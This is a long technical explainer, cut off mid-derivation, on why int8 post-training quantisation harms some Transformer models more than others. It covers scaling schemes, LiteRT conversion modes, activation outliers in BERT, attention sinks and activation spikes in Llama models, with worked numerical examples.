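# Why int8 post-training quantisation damages some Transformer models far more than others, and what this means for the reliability of compressed models

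## How a Transformer is converted to 8-bit integers

Post-training quantisation (PTQ) makes a trained neural network smaller and faster by storing its numbers at lower precision, without training it again. Networks usually train in floating point, a format that uses 32 or 16 bits per number and can represent both very large and very small values. PTQ most often converts these numbers to int8, an 8-bit integer format with only 256 possible values. A model with 7 billion parameters needs 28 GB in 32-bit floating point and 7 GB in int8. Das, Cheng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Large Models for Small Devices* that this difference often determines whether a large model can run on a small device. Int8 also reduces the computation needed for matrix multiplication, by a factor of 16 according to Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021) in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, a guide from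 the chip maker Qualcomm. They judge PTQ sufficient in most cases to reach 8 bits with close to the original accuracy.

### The parts of a Transformer

The Transformer is the network design behind most current language models and many vision models. It splits its input into tokens (pieces of words, or patches of an image) and represents each token by a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each position in the vector is called a channel. In the language model BERT-large, each vector has 1,024 channels, so a text of 256 tokens becomes a table with 256 rows and 1,024 columns. Engineers call such an array a tensor. Some tensors hold weights, which stay fixed after training, while others hold activations, which the model computes for each input.

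The token vectors pass through a stack of blocks, 24 of them in BERT-large. Each block begins with attention, the step in which tokens exchange information. From every token vector the model computes a query, a key and a value, each by multiplication with a weight matrix. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score, and the softmax function turns a token's row of scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

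softmax(a)ᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ)

The token then receives the average of all the values, weighted by those shares, and one more matrix multiplication finishes the step. Next, the feed-forward block processes each token separately. One matrix widens the vector (to 4,096 numbers in BERT-large), a non-linear function such as GELU acts on each number, and a second matrix narrows it again.

Attention and the feed-forward block each add their output to the token's vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. *Transformer Accelerator (TFA)* (Shashank, 2026), which describes a chip that runs Transformers in int8, gives the order that most newer models follow: read the residual stream, normalise it, apply attention or the feed-forward block, and add the result back. This is pre-norm, or x + F(Norm(x)). The original Transformer and BERT use post-norm, Norm(x + F(x)), which normalises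 after the addition and so acts on the stream itself. LayerNorm, the older kind of normalisation, subtracts the mean of a token's vector, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a learned gain and offset to each channel. RMSNorm leaves out the mean and the offset and divides by the root mean square.

Transformers spend most of their computing time in linear layers, which multiply their inputs by weight matrices. Xia, Cui and Cao (2026), in *Efficient INT8 Inference of Small NLP Models on Server CPUs with PyTorch*, profiled BERT-large in 32-bit floating point on two Intel server processors. Linear layers, including a few small operations attached to the multiplications, took 87 to 89 per cent of the time. The attention calculation took 10 to 12 per cent and LayerNorm took less than 1 per cent. Converting only the linear layers therefore gives most of the possible speedup, and many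 tools convert nothing else.

### From real numbers to integers and back

The usual mapping needs two constants. The scale s is the distance between neighbouring integer levels, measured in the units of the original numbers, and the zero-point z is the integer that stands for real 0. For a real number x, the integer q and the recovered value x̂ are

q = clip(round(x / s) + z, −128, 127)

x̂ = s · (q − z)

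where "clip" replaces anything outside the int8 limits by the nearest limit. Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, set out this affine scheme for Google's TensorFlow Lite. They required real 0 to have an exact integer because networks often pad their arrays with zeros.

Suppose a layer's activations run from −1.1 to 4.0. The 256 integers have 255 gaps between them, so s = 5.1 / 255 = 0.02, and z = −73. For x = 1.234, dividing by 0.02 gives 61.7, which rounds to 62, and adding −73 gives q = −11. Converting back gives 0.02 × (−11 + 73) = 1.24. The difference of 0.006 is rounding error, which cannot exceed half a step, here 0.01, for a value inside the range.

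The value x = 5.0 lies outside the range. The formula gives 250 − 73 = 177, but the largest int8 value is 127, so the result is clipped to 127, which converts back to 4.0. The difference of 1.0 is clipping error. Stretching the range to include 5.0 would remove this error, but it would also increase the step from 0.02 to about 0.024 for every other number in the tensor. Nagel and colleagues describe the choice of range as a trade-off between clipping error and rounding error, and calibration methods balance them differently.

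A simpler, symmetric scheme sets z to 0 and takes the scale from the largest absolute value, s = max|x| / 127. For the same activations, this gives s ≈ 0.031, so the steps are about 50% larger than with a free zero-point, and the integers below −35 are never used. According to Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification*, a free zero-point can provide up to one extra bit of precision when the data are lopsided, as many activations are.

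### Multiplying the integers

A linear layer computes each output number as a sum of products over the input channels, y = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢ. Replacing the real numbers by their integer forms, with symmetric weights, gives

y ≈ s_x · s_w · Σᵢ (q_x,ᵢ − z_x) · q_w,ᵢ

The sum now contains only integers, and its result is multiplied by the two scales at the end. For example, suppose a layer has two input channels, holding the earlier value of 1.234 and a second value of 0.40. With a scale of 0.02, these are 62 and 20 steps above zero. The weights are 0.5 and −0.3, which become the integers 50 and −30 with a scale of 0.01. The sum is 62 × 50 − 20 × 30 = 2,500, and multiplying by 0.02 × 0.01 gives 0.500, compared with the exact answer of 0.497.

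The hardware keeps the running sum in a 32-bit integer, because three products of large int8 values can overflow 16 bits, while 32 bits can hold the sum of thousands. The activation zero-point adds little computation. Its contribution, z_x times the sum of the weights, is the same for every input, so software can compute it in advance. Xia and colleagues use this on an older Intel chip that can only multiply unsigned activations by signed weights. They add 128 to every activation and subtract a precomputed correction from the result. LiteRT doesn't allow a zero-point on the weights, because its correction would depend on the activations and have to be recomputed for each input.

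If the next operation also expects int8, the 32-bit sum must be converted back to 8 bits. Jacob and colleagues multiply it by M = s_x · s_w / s_y, where s_y is the scale of the output, then add the output's zero-point, round and clip. With s_y = 0.05 in the example, M is 0.004, and 2,500 becomes 10 steps of 0.05, or 0.5. To let a chip with no floating-point unit multiply by this fraction, they write M as 2⁻ⁿ · M₀, with M₀ between 0.5 and 1. Here 0.004 = 2⁻⁷ × 0.512, so the chip multiplies by a stored integer version of 0.512 and shifts the result seven places to the right. The bias, a constant that many layers add to each output, stays at 32 bits and is added to the sum before this rescaling.

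### Who shares a scale

The saving requires s_x and s_w to be the same for every term of the sum. Suppose the second input channel had its own finer scale, 0.004, so that its 0.40 became 100 steps. The products would then be 3,100 and −3,000. Their sum, 100, could not be converted back to a real number, because one unit of the first product is worth 0.0002 and one unit of the second only 0.00004. The hardware would have to rescale each product before adding it, bringing back the slow multiplication that integers were meant to avoid.

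Other divisions do no harm. Each token has its own row of sums, so each token can have its own activation scale. Each output channel likewise has its own column of the weight matrix and can have its own weight scale. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothQuant*, write the whole layer as

Y = diag(Δ_X) · (X̄ · W̄) · diag(Δ_W)

Here X̄ and W̄ are the integer matrices, Δ_X holds one scale per token, and Δ_W holds one per output channel. Both sets of scales are outside the integer product. A scale per input channel would have to go between X̄ and W̄. This would slow down the fast integer routines on GPUs, because they rely on long sequences of integer operations that slower instructions would interrupt.

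"Per-channel" refers to output channels when applied to weights and to input channels when applied to activations. Per-channel scales add little computation for weights, but Krishnamoorthi (2018), in *Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference*, did not consider them for activations because they complicate the inner product. Krishnamoorthi recommended one scale per channel for weights and one per layer for activations.

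In the BERT-large example, per-tensor quantisation uses one scale for all 262,144 activations that enter a linear layer. Per-token quantisation uses 256 scales, each for 1,024 activations. Per-group quantisation splits each channel or vector into blocks with their own scales, but the chip must then add up partial sums with different scales. Nagel and colleagues noted in 2021 that most integer accelerators could not do this. Per-tensor quantisation was the only arrangement they all supported. Shashank's chip supports symmetric per-tensor quantisation and nothing finer, so the software must handle any tensor for which a single scale works badly.

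A second choice is when to set an activation's scale. Engineers set a static scale before deployment by running sample inputs through the model (calibration), and it then stays fixed. The software computes a dynamic scale at run time from the current activations. According to Xia and colleagues, static scales usually add less overhead at run time, while dynamic ones can sometimes preserve more accuracy.

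### The three conversions in LiteRT

LiteRT is Google's software for running models on phones and smaller devices. Google introduced it in 2024, building on TensorFlow Lite (Wang, Parikh and colleagues, 2026, *LiteRT*). Its tools offer three ways of using int8, and each converts a very different portion of the model.

| | Weight-only | Dynamic-range | Full-integer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored as int8 | Weights | Weights | Weights and activations |
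| Computed in int8 | Nothing | Products in the layers that have weights | All operations, or all that have an integer version |
| Left in floating point | All arithmetic | Layer outputs, softmax, normalisation, residual additions | Nothing in integer-only mode |
| Activation scales | None | Dynamic | Static |
| Typical hardware | Any processor with floating point | CPUs, some GPUs | Microcontrollers, Edge TPU, NPUs |

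Weight-only conversion mainly changes how the weights are stored, since the software turns each int8 weight back into a floating-point number before using it. According to Google's *AI Edge Quantizer*, the documentation for a conversion tool now called LiteRT Quantizer, this method usually gives the best model quality of the three but does not make the model faster and may even slow it down.

Dynamic-range conversion stores the weights as int8 and converts the activations to int8 only for multiplication. Kelly (2024), in *Faster Dynamically Quantized Inference with XNNPack*, explains the steps for LiteRT's main CPU library. For each row of the activation tensor, the library finds the range, computes a scale and zero-point, converts the row to int8, multiplies it by the weights, and returns the output in 32-bit floating point. In a Transformer's linear layer a row is normally one token, so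 this is per-token quantisation. The conversion requires no sample data and can proceed even if some operations have no int8 version.

Full-integer conversion puts the activations into int8 and keeps them in that format between operations. Google's LiteRT guide, *Post-training quantization*, specifies about 100 to 500 sample inputs for setting the static scales. It also describes two easily confused variants. One uses floating point for any operation that has no integer version. The other uses only integers, including for the model's input and output, because 8-bit microcontrollers and Google's Edge TPU accelerator can run only integer operations. An experimental third option, usually called W8A16, keeps 8-bit weights but uses 16 bits for activations. It can improve accuracy considerably, but Google describes it as noticeably slower, and LiteRT's existing hardware accelerators cannot run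 it.

LiteRT's 8-bit specification defines which values share a scale in a full-integer model. Activations are quantised asymmetrically, with one scale per tensor. Weights are quantised symmetrically, to integers between −127 and 127, and may have one scale per output channel. The specification is inconsistent about which layers can have these per-channel weight scales. Its prose limits them to two kinds of convolution, which would leave a Transformer's linear layers with one scale per matrix, but its table of operations also allows them for fully connected layers. The table is probably more current, since Google's conversion tool also offers a choice between per-channel and per-tensor weights for these layers. For static int8 activations, the tool allows only per-tensor scales.

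Moving from dynamic-range to full-integer conversion changes when the activation scales are set, and it also replaces the separate scale for each token with one for the whole tensor. Softmax and the additions to the residual stream, which dynamic-range conversion leaves in floating point, also become int8 operations. Kelly, a Google engineer, calls full-integer conversion hard and error-prone, with no guarantee of accuracy. Kelly could not apply it to the main network of the image generator Stable Diffusion because some operations had no integer version.

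The choice between dynamic-range conversion and static scales often depends on the hardware. Google recommends dynamic-range conversion for CPUs and GPUs, and static scales for NPUs, the neural accelerators in phones and cars. Converting a model to int8 may not make it faster on a CPU. In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) ran one int8 version of ResNet-50, an image classifier, with the same software on four processors. It ran 1.83 times faster than the floating-point version on a Raspberry Pi 5, which has an instruction for int8 dot products, but 1.76 times slower on a desktop Core i9 without such an instruction.

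### What the names leave open

"Dynamic range" also has an older meaning, unrelated to run time: the ratio between the largest and smallest magnitudes in a signal or tensor. Krishnamoorthi uses the phrase in roughly this sense when attributing the easy conversion of some image networks to the low dynamic ranges of their activations. A tensor with a wide dynamic range is difficult for any scheme with shared scales, including dynamic-range conversion.

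A user can learn even less from the label "int8" in a model file's name. Apple's *w8* preset converts the weights to int8 but not the activations. Google's tutorial *LiteRT CLI 101* puts both weight-only and dynamic-range conversion under the heading "Quantize weights to INT8". NVIDIA's *Working with Quantized Types* describes symmetric scales for both weights and activations, whereas LiteRT quantises activations asymmetrically. Xiao and colleagues convert the matrix multiplications but keep softmax and LayerNorm in 16-bit floating point, so such a model could not run on an integer-only chip.

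Two tools can convert roughly the same parts of a model to int8 and get very different results. Shin compared two such tools on DETR, an object detector that joins a convolutional image network to a Transformer. Both tools, in effect, converted the convolutional part to int8 and left most or all of the Transformer in floating point. With ONNX Runtime, a widely used open-source tool, DETR lost 36.9 per cent of its mean average precision, the standard score for detection. With the compiler from the chip maker DEEPX, the score rose by 0.2 per cent, which is within noise. The two tests used different numbers of images and different image sizes, so the comparison is loose, but these differences could hardly explain such a large gap. Shin infers, by ruling out the alternatives, that the gap arose because the tools chose their activation ranges differently.

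*Post-Training Quantization of OpenPangu Models for Efficient Deployment on Atlas A2* (2025) reports that the language model openPangu-Embedded-7B scored 85.37 on the HumanEval programming test in both 16-bit and int8 form, while DETR lost 42.9 per cent of its score when Shin converted both of its halves to int8. Differences between the quantisation schemes may explain part of this contrast, but Transformers of similar size also lose very different amounts of accuracy when the same tool converts them with the same settings, and the formula for q is identical in every case.

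## How one extreme activation costs the others their precision

When a whole tensor shares one scale, its largest value sets the quantisation step for all the others. The further that value exceeds the typical one, the more precision the others lose.

### The size of the rounding error

If the step s is small compared with the spread of the values, a value is about equally likely to fall anywhere between two neighbouring levels. Its rounding error e then lies anywhere between −s/2 and s/2 with equal probability, and the mean of its square is

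(1/s) ∫ e² de = s²/12

with the integral running from −s/2 to s/2. The typical error, the square root of this, is about 0.29 steps. Jokar (2026), in *Transforms for LLM Quantization*, a survey of ways to reshape tensors before rounding them, traces the model to a 1948 paper by Bennett. It works well only if the steps are fine and next to nothing lies outside the range.

An error matters in relation to the signal. The signal-to-quantisation-noise ratio (SQNR) divides the mean square of the original values by the mean square of the errors. Engineers express it in decibels, where 10 dB is a factor of 10 and 20 dB a factor of 100. For values centred on zero with standard deviation σ and a symmetric int8 range up to M, the step is M/127, so

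SQNR = 10 log₁₀(12σ² / s²) ≈ 52.9 − 20 log₁₀(M/σ)

Only the ratio M/σ can vary. Each time it doubles, the SQNR falls by 6 dB, about as much as removing one bit would lower it.

Int8 does well when there are no outliers. *FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference* (van Baalen, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2023) compared it with 8-bit floating-point formats, whose levels lie closer together near zero. Int8 had the lowest mean squared error for evenly spread values and was a close second for normally distributed ones, which are common in neural networks. Formats with more exponent bits did best only when the data contained outliers. According to van Baalen and colleagues, mean squared error correlates strongly with the effect of noise on a network.

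### One outlier among 768 values

BERT-base has 768 channels, so each token's vector has 768 values. Suppose that 767 of them follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the last one is an outlier. A range of ±3.5 would usually cover all the ordinary values. The table shows what happens to them when the range has to extend to an outlier of 60 or 600.

| Range | Step | Levels available to values within ±3 | SQNR of the ordinary values |
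|---|---|---|---|
| ±3.5 | 0.028 | 219 | 42.0 dB |
| ±60 | 0.47 | 13 | 17.3 dB |
| ±600 | 4.72 | 3 | 0.3 dB |

With an outlier of 60, the ordinary values lose almost 25 dB of precision, or about four of their eight bits. A value of 0.2 becomes 0, and 0.3 becomes 0.47. Most of the 256 integers represent numbers between 3 and 60 or between −60 and −3, where the vector has almost no values.

With an outlier of 600, any value closer to zero than 2.36 rounds to zero, including about 98% of the ordinary values. The remaining 14 or so become 4.72 or −4.72. The mean squared error is 0.94, nearly as large as the signal itself. The formula s²/12 would give 1.86, but it no longer applies because the values cluster in the middle of one very wide step.

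A free zero-point helps a little if all the outliers have the same sign. For example, a range from −3.5 to 60 has a step of 0.25, which recovers 5.6 dB of the 25 dB lost. But a free zero-point can at best halve the step, which is not enough for a tensor whose largest value is hundreds of times the typical one.

A single SQNR for the whole tensor can hide this damage. *INT v.s. FP* (2025), a study of low-bit number formats, uses the usual definition, which takes the ratio over the whole vector. By that definition, raising the outlier from 60 to 600 increases the SQNR from 24.9 dB to 27.0 dB even though the ordinary values disappear, because the outlier supplies nearly all of the signal's power and int8 stores it exactly. The crest factor, which Jokar defines as the largest magnitude divided by the root mean square of the whole group, changes little between these two cases. It is already 25.2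 with an outlier of 60 and cannot exceed the square root of the number of values, here 27.7. Detecting the loss requires measuring the ordinary channels separately.

### Clipping moves the error to the outlier

The alternative is to keep the range at ±3.5 and clip the outlier. The ordinary values then keep their 42 dB, but the outlier falls from 60 to 3.5, an error of 56.5, or 3,192 when squared. With the wider range, the squared rounding errors of the ordinary values total about 14, so clipping increases the total squared error more than 200 times. A calibration method that minimises squared error would therefore set the limit at 59.8, which barely clips this vector.

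Squared error counts every channel equally, although the next layer may depend on some channels more than others. A linear layer multiplies each error by a weight and adds up the products. If the weights on the other 767 channels are similar in size, their rounding errors partly cancel and add up to about 3.8 times a typical weight. The clipping error contributes 56.5 times the weight on the outlier's channel, so clipping does less harm only if that weight is smaller than about a fifteenth of a typical one. The choice of range therefore depends on how the network uses the outlier as well as on the distribution of the values.

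### The first diagnosis, in BERT-base

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2021), in *Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization*, were the first to trace this failure through a Transformer in detail. They fine-tuned BERT-base separately for eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of English language tests, then converted all weights and activations to int8, with static per-tensor scales for the activations. For each task they tried several ways of setting the ranges and kept the best-scoring one.

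| Task | What the model must decide | 32-bit | W8A8 | Only weights in int8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatical? | 57.27 | 54.74 | 58.63 |
| SST-2 | Is the review positive or negative? | 93.12 | 92.55 | 92.55 |
| MRPC | Do two sentences mean the same? | 88.36 | 88.53 | 88.74 |
| STS-B | How similar are two sentences? | 89.09 | 81.02 | 89.05 |
| QQP | Do two questions ask the same thing? | 89.72 | 83.81 | 89.72 |
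| MNLI | Does one sentence imply another, contradict it, or neither? | 84.91 | 50.31 | 84.58 |
| QNLI | Does the passage answer the question? | 91.58 | 52.32 | 91.43 |
| RTE | Does one text imply another? | 70.40 | 64.98 | 71.12 |
| Average | | 83.06 | 71.03 | 83.23 |

Converting only the activations to int8 lowered the average score to 70.25, while converting only the weights left it unchanged, so the weights were not the problem. The losses also varied widely between tasks. MNLI fell by almost 35 points and QNLI dropped close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but SST-2 lost about half a point.

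To find the activations responsible, Bondarenko and colleagues left one kind at a time in floating point and quantised the others. They kept the weights at 32 bits and used a simpler method to set the ranges, so MNLI started from an even lower score, 42.67. Leaving the softmax output in floating point raised it to 50.35. Leaving the residual sum after the feed-forward block in floating point raised it to 82.56, and raised QNLI from 50.74 to 89.73. Most of the improvement came from the last part of the network, since leaving this sum unquantised only in layers 10 and 11 raised MNLI to 81.24.

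This happened because, in the 11th layer, the feed-forward block's input had a modest range, but the output it was added to contained strong outliers. The quantisation range for their sum has to cover the outliers, so the smaller values from the input are rounded in coarse steps, as in the worked example.

A few channels produced the outliers across many inputs, and the outliers tended to appear at the separator token, which BERT places after each sentence. The researchers suspected that the network learns these values to steer attention towards that token. They found similarly mismatched ranges in BERT-large, RoBERTa and two smaller related models.

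Keeping the 36 worst of the 161 activations at 16 bits brought the average back to 82.43. Bondarenko and colleagues also cite an earlier int8 version of BERT, Q8BERT, which scored 89.34 on QNLI without retraining. Q8BERT used dynamic activation scales and left softmax, GELU and LayerNorm in floating point. The two versions started from slightly different models, but a 37-point gap on the same task must come mainly from the conversion scheme.

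### A repeat in 2026

In March 2026, Kaliaperumal (2026), in *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization*, repeated the experiment with BERT-base on QNLI and added a version with clipping.

| Version | QNLI accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 89.66 |
| W8A8, range set by the largest value | 54.33 |
| Mixed precision | 89.42 |
| Three groups of channels, one scale each | 66.12 |
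| W8A8, range set by the 99.9th percentile | 50.54 |

The mixed-precision version kept the inputs to the residual sums in 16-bit floating point, along with the output layers of attention and the feed-forward block. Its near-complete recovery is consistent with the 2021 diagnosis, as are Kaliaperumal's measurements of the unquantised model. In that model, the 1% of channels with the most energy (the sum of their squared values) held 15% of the total at the embeddings, where tokens enter the network, and 55% at layer 11. Kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, rose from 9 to 271 between the same two points. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

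These results cover one model, one task and one random seed, as Kaliaperumal acknowledges. The int8 versions were no smaller or faster than the original. The W8A8 file took up 418.3 MB, against 417.7 MB in 32-bit form, and the median time per batch on an RTX 3050 graphics card was 58.6 milliseconds, against 58.4 for the original. Kaliaperumal gives the storage format and a lack of suitable int8 routines as likely reasons. A true int8 copy of 110 million weights would need about 110 MB, so the software probably rounded the weights to int8 levels but still stored them in 32 bits. Bondarenko and colleagues also simulated int8 in floating point. Simulation gives a reasonable estimate of accuracy, but it cannot show how much faster a deployed int8 model would run or how much memory it would save.

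### Why clipping made it worse

A range set by the 99.9th percentile clips about one value in a thousand. For a text of 128 tokens, that is about 98 of the 98,304 values in each residual sum. The clipped values are the largest ones, and they sit in the same few channels. Kaliaperumal tried percentile thresholds from 99.0 to 99.99, and accuracy stayed at about 50.54%. Even the 99.99th percentile clips about ten values per text in each residual sum, which may be enough to affect the outlier channels of the separator tokens.

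Kaliaperumal concludes that the dominant channels carry information the model needs, and an earlier experiment supports this. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) identified two outlier channels in BERT-base (308 and 381) and switched them off by setting their LayerNorm gain and offset to zero in every layer. Doing this after fine-tuning lowered scores by 27.9 points on MNLI, 20.8 on SST-2 and 12.2 on QNLI, while switching off two random channels changed these scores by at most 0.3 points. But when the researchers removed the outlier channels before fine-tuning, the losses on the same tasks were only 1.4 to 2.3 points. The network seems able to learn to represent the channels' information elsewhere, but a model that already relies on those channels performs much worse without them.

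A more specific explanation is that one outlier affects all the other channels through the standard deviation that LayerNorm divides by. In the worked example, the vector with an outlier of 60 has a standard deviation of 2.38. Clipping the outlier to 3.5 lowers this to 1.01, so every ordinary channel is about 2.4 times too large after normalisation. With an outlier of 600, the factor would be more than 20. BERT is a post-norm model, so an error in a residual sum directly affects this division.

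In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that this rescaling is the main function of such outliers. In several language models, they found that an outlier channel's learned gain was far below average, for example 0.006 compared with 1. The channel therefore adds little to the normalised output directly, even though it shrinks everything else. The earlier calculation for a linear layer would suggest that such a channel is safe to clip. However, when they trained a 2-billion-parameter model with its residual stream capped at 100, training broke down. With a cap of 1,000, it finished with a slightly higher loss. They also cite earlier findings that clipping such values in a trained model often makes its output nearly random. Their experiments used pre-norm language models, and nobody appears to have tested the explanation on BERT by clipping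 the outliers while keeping the original divisor.

Some outliers are safe to remove. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Suppression*, clipped the GELU outputs inside the feed-forward blocks of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. On QNLI, cutting values of up to 100 down to 10 left accuracy at 91.02%, and only about 3% of the tokens had such values. With stronger clipping, accuracy dropped suddenly to 85.93%. *DINOv3* (2025), on a family of vision Transformers from Meta, reports that removing outlier channels after training made no significant difference, although suppressing them during training reduced performance. The model's final normalisation had learned to scale these channels down strongly. A percentile threshold selects values by size alone, so it cannot separate outliers that are safe to remove from those that are not.

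The score of 50.54% is also the QNLI validation accuracy of Hugging Face's *hBERTv1_no_pretrain_qnli*. That model evidently learned nothing from its training, since its loss of 0.6931 is what a model gets by giving both answers even odds on every item. Another of Kaliaperumal's versions, with two groups of channels, scored 49.46%, and the two scores add up to exactly 100%. Most likely, one of the two quantised models answered "yes" to every question and the other always answered "no". If so, clipping lowered the score by only four points because the W8A8 model's accuracy was already close to chance.

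### Two ways to sort channels into groups

Separate scales for groups of channels can protect the ordinary values, but two studies that used three groups recovered very different amounts of accuracy. Bondarenko and colleagues (2021) reached 91.07% on QNLI with three groups of 256 channels, while Kaliaperumal (2026) reached 66.12%. The two W8A8 models had similar scores before grouping, about 52% and 54%.

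The order of the channels is a likely reason. Bondarenko and colleagues sorted them by range, which put all the outlier channels in one group and let the other two groups use fine steps. Kaliaperumal instead describes sorting the channels by magnitude and then distributing them across the groups, to avoid concentrating the outliers in any one of them. But a single outlier is enough to force coarse steps on its whole group, so spreading the outliers out reduces precision in as many groups as possible.

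Kaliaperumal's results fit this account, with accuracy rising from 49.46% with two groups to 66.12% with three and 86.18% with four. If the two channels that Kovaleva and colleagues identified cause most of the damage, and each falls in a different group, then two groups leave no channel unaffected, three leave a third of them unaffected and four leave half. Bondarenko and colleagues also tested three groups without sorting and got 80.74%. In the original order, channels 308 and 381 both fall in the middle group, so the other two groups are unaffected.

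This remains an inference. Kaliaperumal attributes the jump at four groups to the dominant channels finally receiving their own scales. That explanation does not match the described procedure, so the text or the code may be inaccurate. The two studies also differed in other details, such as Kaliaperumal's use of symmetric scales for the activations.

### How errors add up along the residual stream

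An error in one layer can travel along the residual stream to all the later ones. Kaliaperumal derives that the error ε_l at layer l is the sum of the errors ε_{f,k} of all the earlier blocks:

ε_l = Σ_{k<l} ε_{f,k}

How fast this sum grows depends on whether the errors cancel. BERT-base has 24 residual additions, two in each layer. If each added an independent random error of the same size, the total would be about 4.9 times a single error, a loss of 14 dB. A signal that started at 42 dB could tolerate that loss, but one that started at 17 dB would end up at about 3 dB. Errors that always point in the same direction would add up to 24 times a single error. Clipping produces such errors because it always shifts an extreme value in the same direction, toward zero. A model that gives the same answer to every question also suggests that the errors share a direction, since random errors would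 scatter the answers.

The equation is only a rough guide to BERT because it omits LayerNorm, which rescales both the signal and the inherited error after every addition, and ignores how a block transforms the errors in its input. The 2021 test also indicates that most of the damage arose in a few places where the outliers were largest, rather than building up slowly and evenly. If all twelve layers had contributed equally, protecting one sum in each of two layers could not have restored the MNLI score from 42.67 to 81.24.

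### Why some tasks survive the same noise

Bondarenko and colleagues found the same outlier pattern for all the GLUE tasks, so milder outliers do not explain why SST-2 escaped the damage. The SST-2 model also needs its outlier channels, as its score fell by 20.8 points when Kovaleva and colleagues switched them off.

These two facts are compatible because the interventions damage different values. Switching off a channel removes the outlier and leaves the ordinary values intact, while int8 with a wide range stores the outlier accurately but rounds the ordinary values coarsely. Deciding whether a review in SST-2 is positive apparently requires the outliers but only a coarse version of everything else. MNLI seems to require both the outliers and precise ordinary values.

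The effect of noise also depends on the margin of each decision. A classifier picks the answer with the highest score, so noise changes the answer only when it exceeds the gap between the top two scores. If quantisation adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to that gap, an answer with a lead of 1 changes about 16% of the time, and one with a lead of 4 about once in 30,000 cases. Noise that severely reduces accuracy on a task with many close calls can therefore have little effect on a task where the model usually decides by a wide margin. Bondarenko and colleagues did not report these margins, so this explanation remains untested for their models.

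The form of the input does not seem to explain the difference between tasks. SST-2 presents a single sentence, while MNLI and QNLI require the model to compare two texts, but MRPC also requires comparing two sentences and its score did not fall.

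## Where extreme activations come from and which operations they reach

An extreme activation does damage only if quantisation rounds the tensor that contains it, and then only to the values that share its scale. Two models with equally large activations can therefore lose very different amounts of accuracy, depending on where in the network those activations arise, how many tokens have them, and which tensors are converted to integers.

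### Outlier channels and massive activations

"Outlier" can refer to two patterns. An outlier channel is a coordinate whose values are far larger than the rest for many tokens. A massive activation, or spike, is an extreme value in a few coordinates of a few tokens, often the first token or a punctuation mark.

Under per-tensor quantisation, a spike in one token or an outlier channel sets the step for the whole table. Per-token scales help against spikes but not against outlier channels. Take a text of 256 tokens whose ordinary values have a standard deviation of 1. If one token has a spike of 600, its row gets a step of 4.7, but the other 255 rows keep a step of about 0.03. If one channel instead holds 60 for every token, every row gets a step of 0.47, the same as under per-tensor quantisation. A separate scale for that channel would solve the problem, but fast integer multiplication does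 not allow per-channel scales for activations.

Real models often mix the patterns. Wei and colleagues found, for example, that BERT's outlier channels take even larger values at separators and commas. *Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) reports that, at the feed-forward outputs of BERT-base's layers 10 and 11, over 97% of values more than six standard deviations from the mean coincided with separators, full stops and commas.

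### Heads that do nothing

Attention runs as several parallel copies, called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. BERT-base has 12 heads per layer, and each produces 64 of the 768 channels. Channel 180, which has the most outliers, comes from the third head. Bondarenko and colleagues found that this head often gave almost all its attention to separators, full stops and commas. The value vectors of those tokens were close to zero, so the head added almost nothing to the residual stream. In a small vision Transformer, uninformative patches, such as pieces of background, played the same role.

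Their explanation starts from the softmax function, which gives each token a share of a head's attention. The shares always add up to 1, so the head cannot ignore every token. When no update would help, the head can come closest to making none by putting its attention on a token with a near-zero value vector. Researchers call a token an attention sink if it receives much of the attention regardless of its meaning. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, cites a finding that the first token often gets the highest attention in 98% of the heads of widely used language models.

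All the other tokens must then receive shares close to zero, which requires a large gap between the sink's score and theirs. Suppose a text has one sink and 127 other tokens with equal, lower scores. The gap must be 9.4 to limit those 127 tokens to a combined 1% of the attention, and 11.7 to limit them to 0.1%. Each further tenfold reduction adds another 2.3 to the gap, and no finite gap brings a share to exactly zero.

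Attention scores come from vectors that have passed through LayerNorm, which shrinks an outlier along with everything else. The feed-forward block in the previous layer must therefore output a very large value to produce a wide gap between scores after normalisation. Softmax never outputs an exact zero, so there is always a small gradient towards widening the gap further. Bondarenko and colleagues therefore expect outliers to grow the longer a model trains.

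They present this as a hypothesis. Its best support is that new models they trained with a softmax that can output exact zeros, or with a gate that can switch a head off, had much smaller outliers. The last step of the argument is weaker, because an outlier's normalised value makes most of its possible gain early in the outlier's growth. In the earlier example of 768 values, raising the outlier from 60 to 600 lifts its normalised value only from 25.2 to 27.7, although the typical size of the other channels does shrink from 0.42 to 0.05.

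### How one block produces a spike

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces spikes through pre-norm language models from the Llama and Qwen families. It counts attention and feed-forward blocks separately, so Llama 2 7B has 64 blocks. The model's largest activations are unremarkable until block 4, the feed-forward block of the second layer, where they jump by orders of magnitude. These spikes stay almost level until block 62 and then disappear.

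The plateau occurs because each block only adds to the residual stream, so a large value stays there until a later block cancels it. The blocks in between add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the spike. Near the end of the network, one or a few blocks cancel the spike by adding a value of similar size and opposite sign.

These models use a gated feed-forward block, which has three weight matrices instead of two:

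FFN(h) = W_down · (SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h)

Here h is the token's normalised vector, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e⁻ˣ) is close to x for large positive inputs and close to 0 for large negative ones. The first two matrices widen the vector, and W_down, the down-projection, narrows it again.

For spike tokens in Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues found that SiLU changed its input very little. If it is left out, each inner number is the product of two weighted sums of h, and output channel k becomes a quadratic form:

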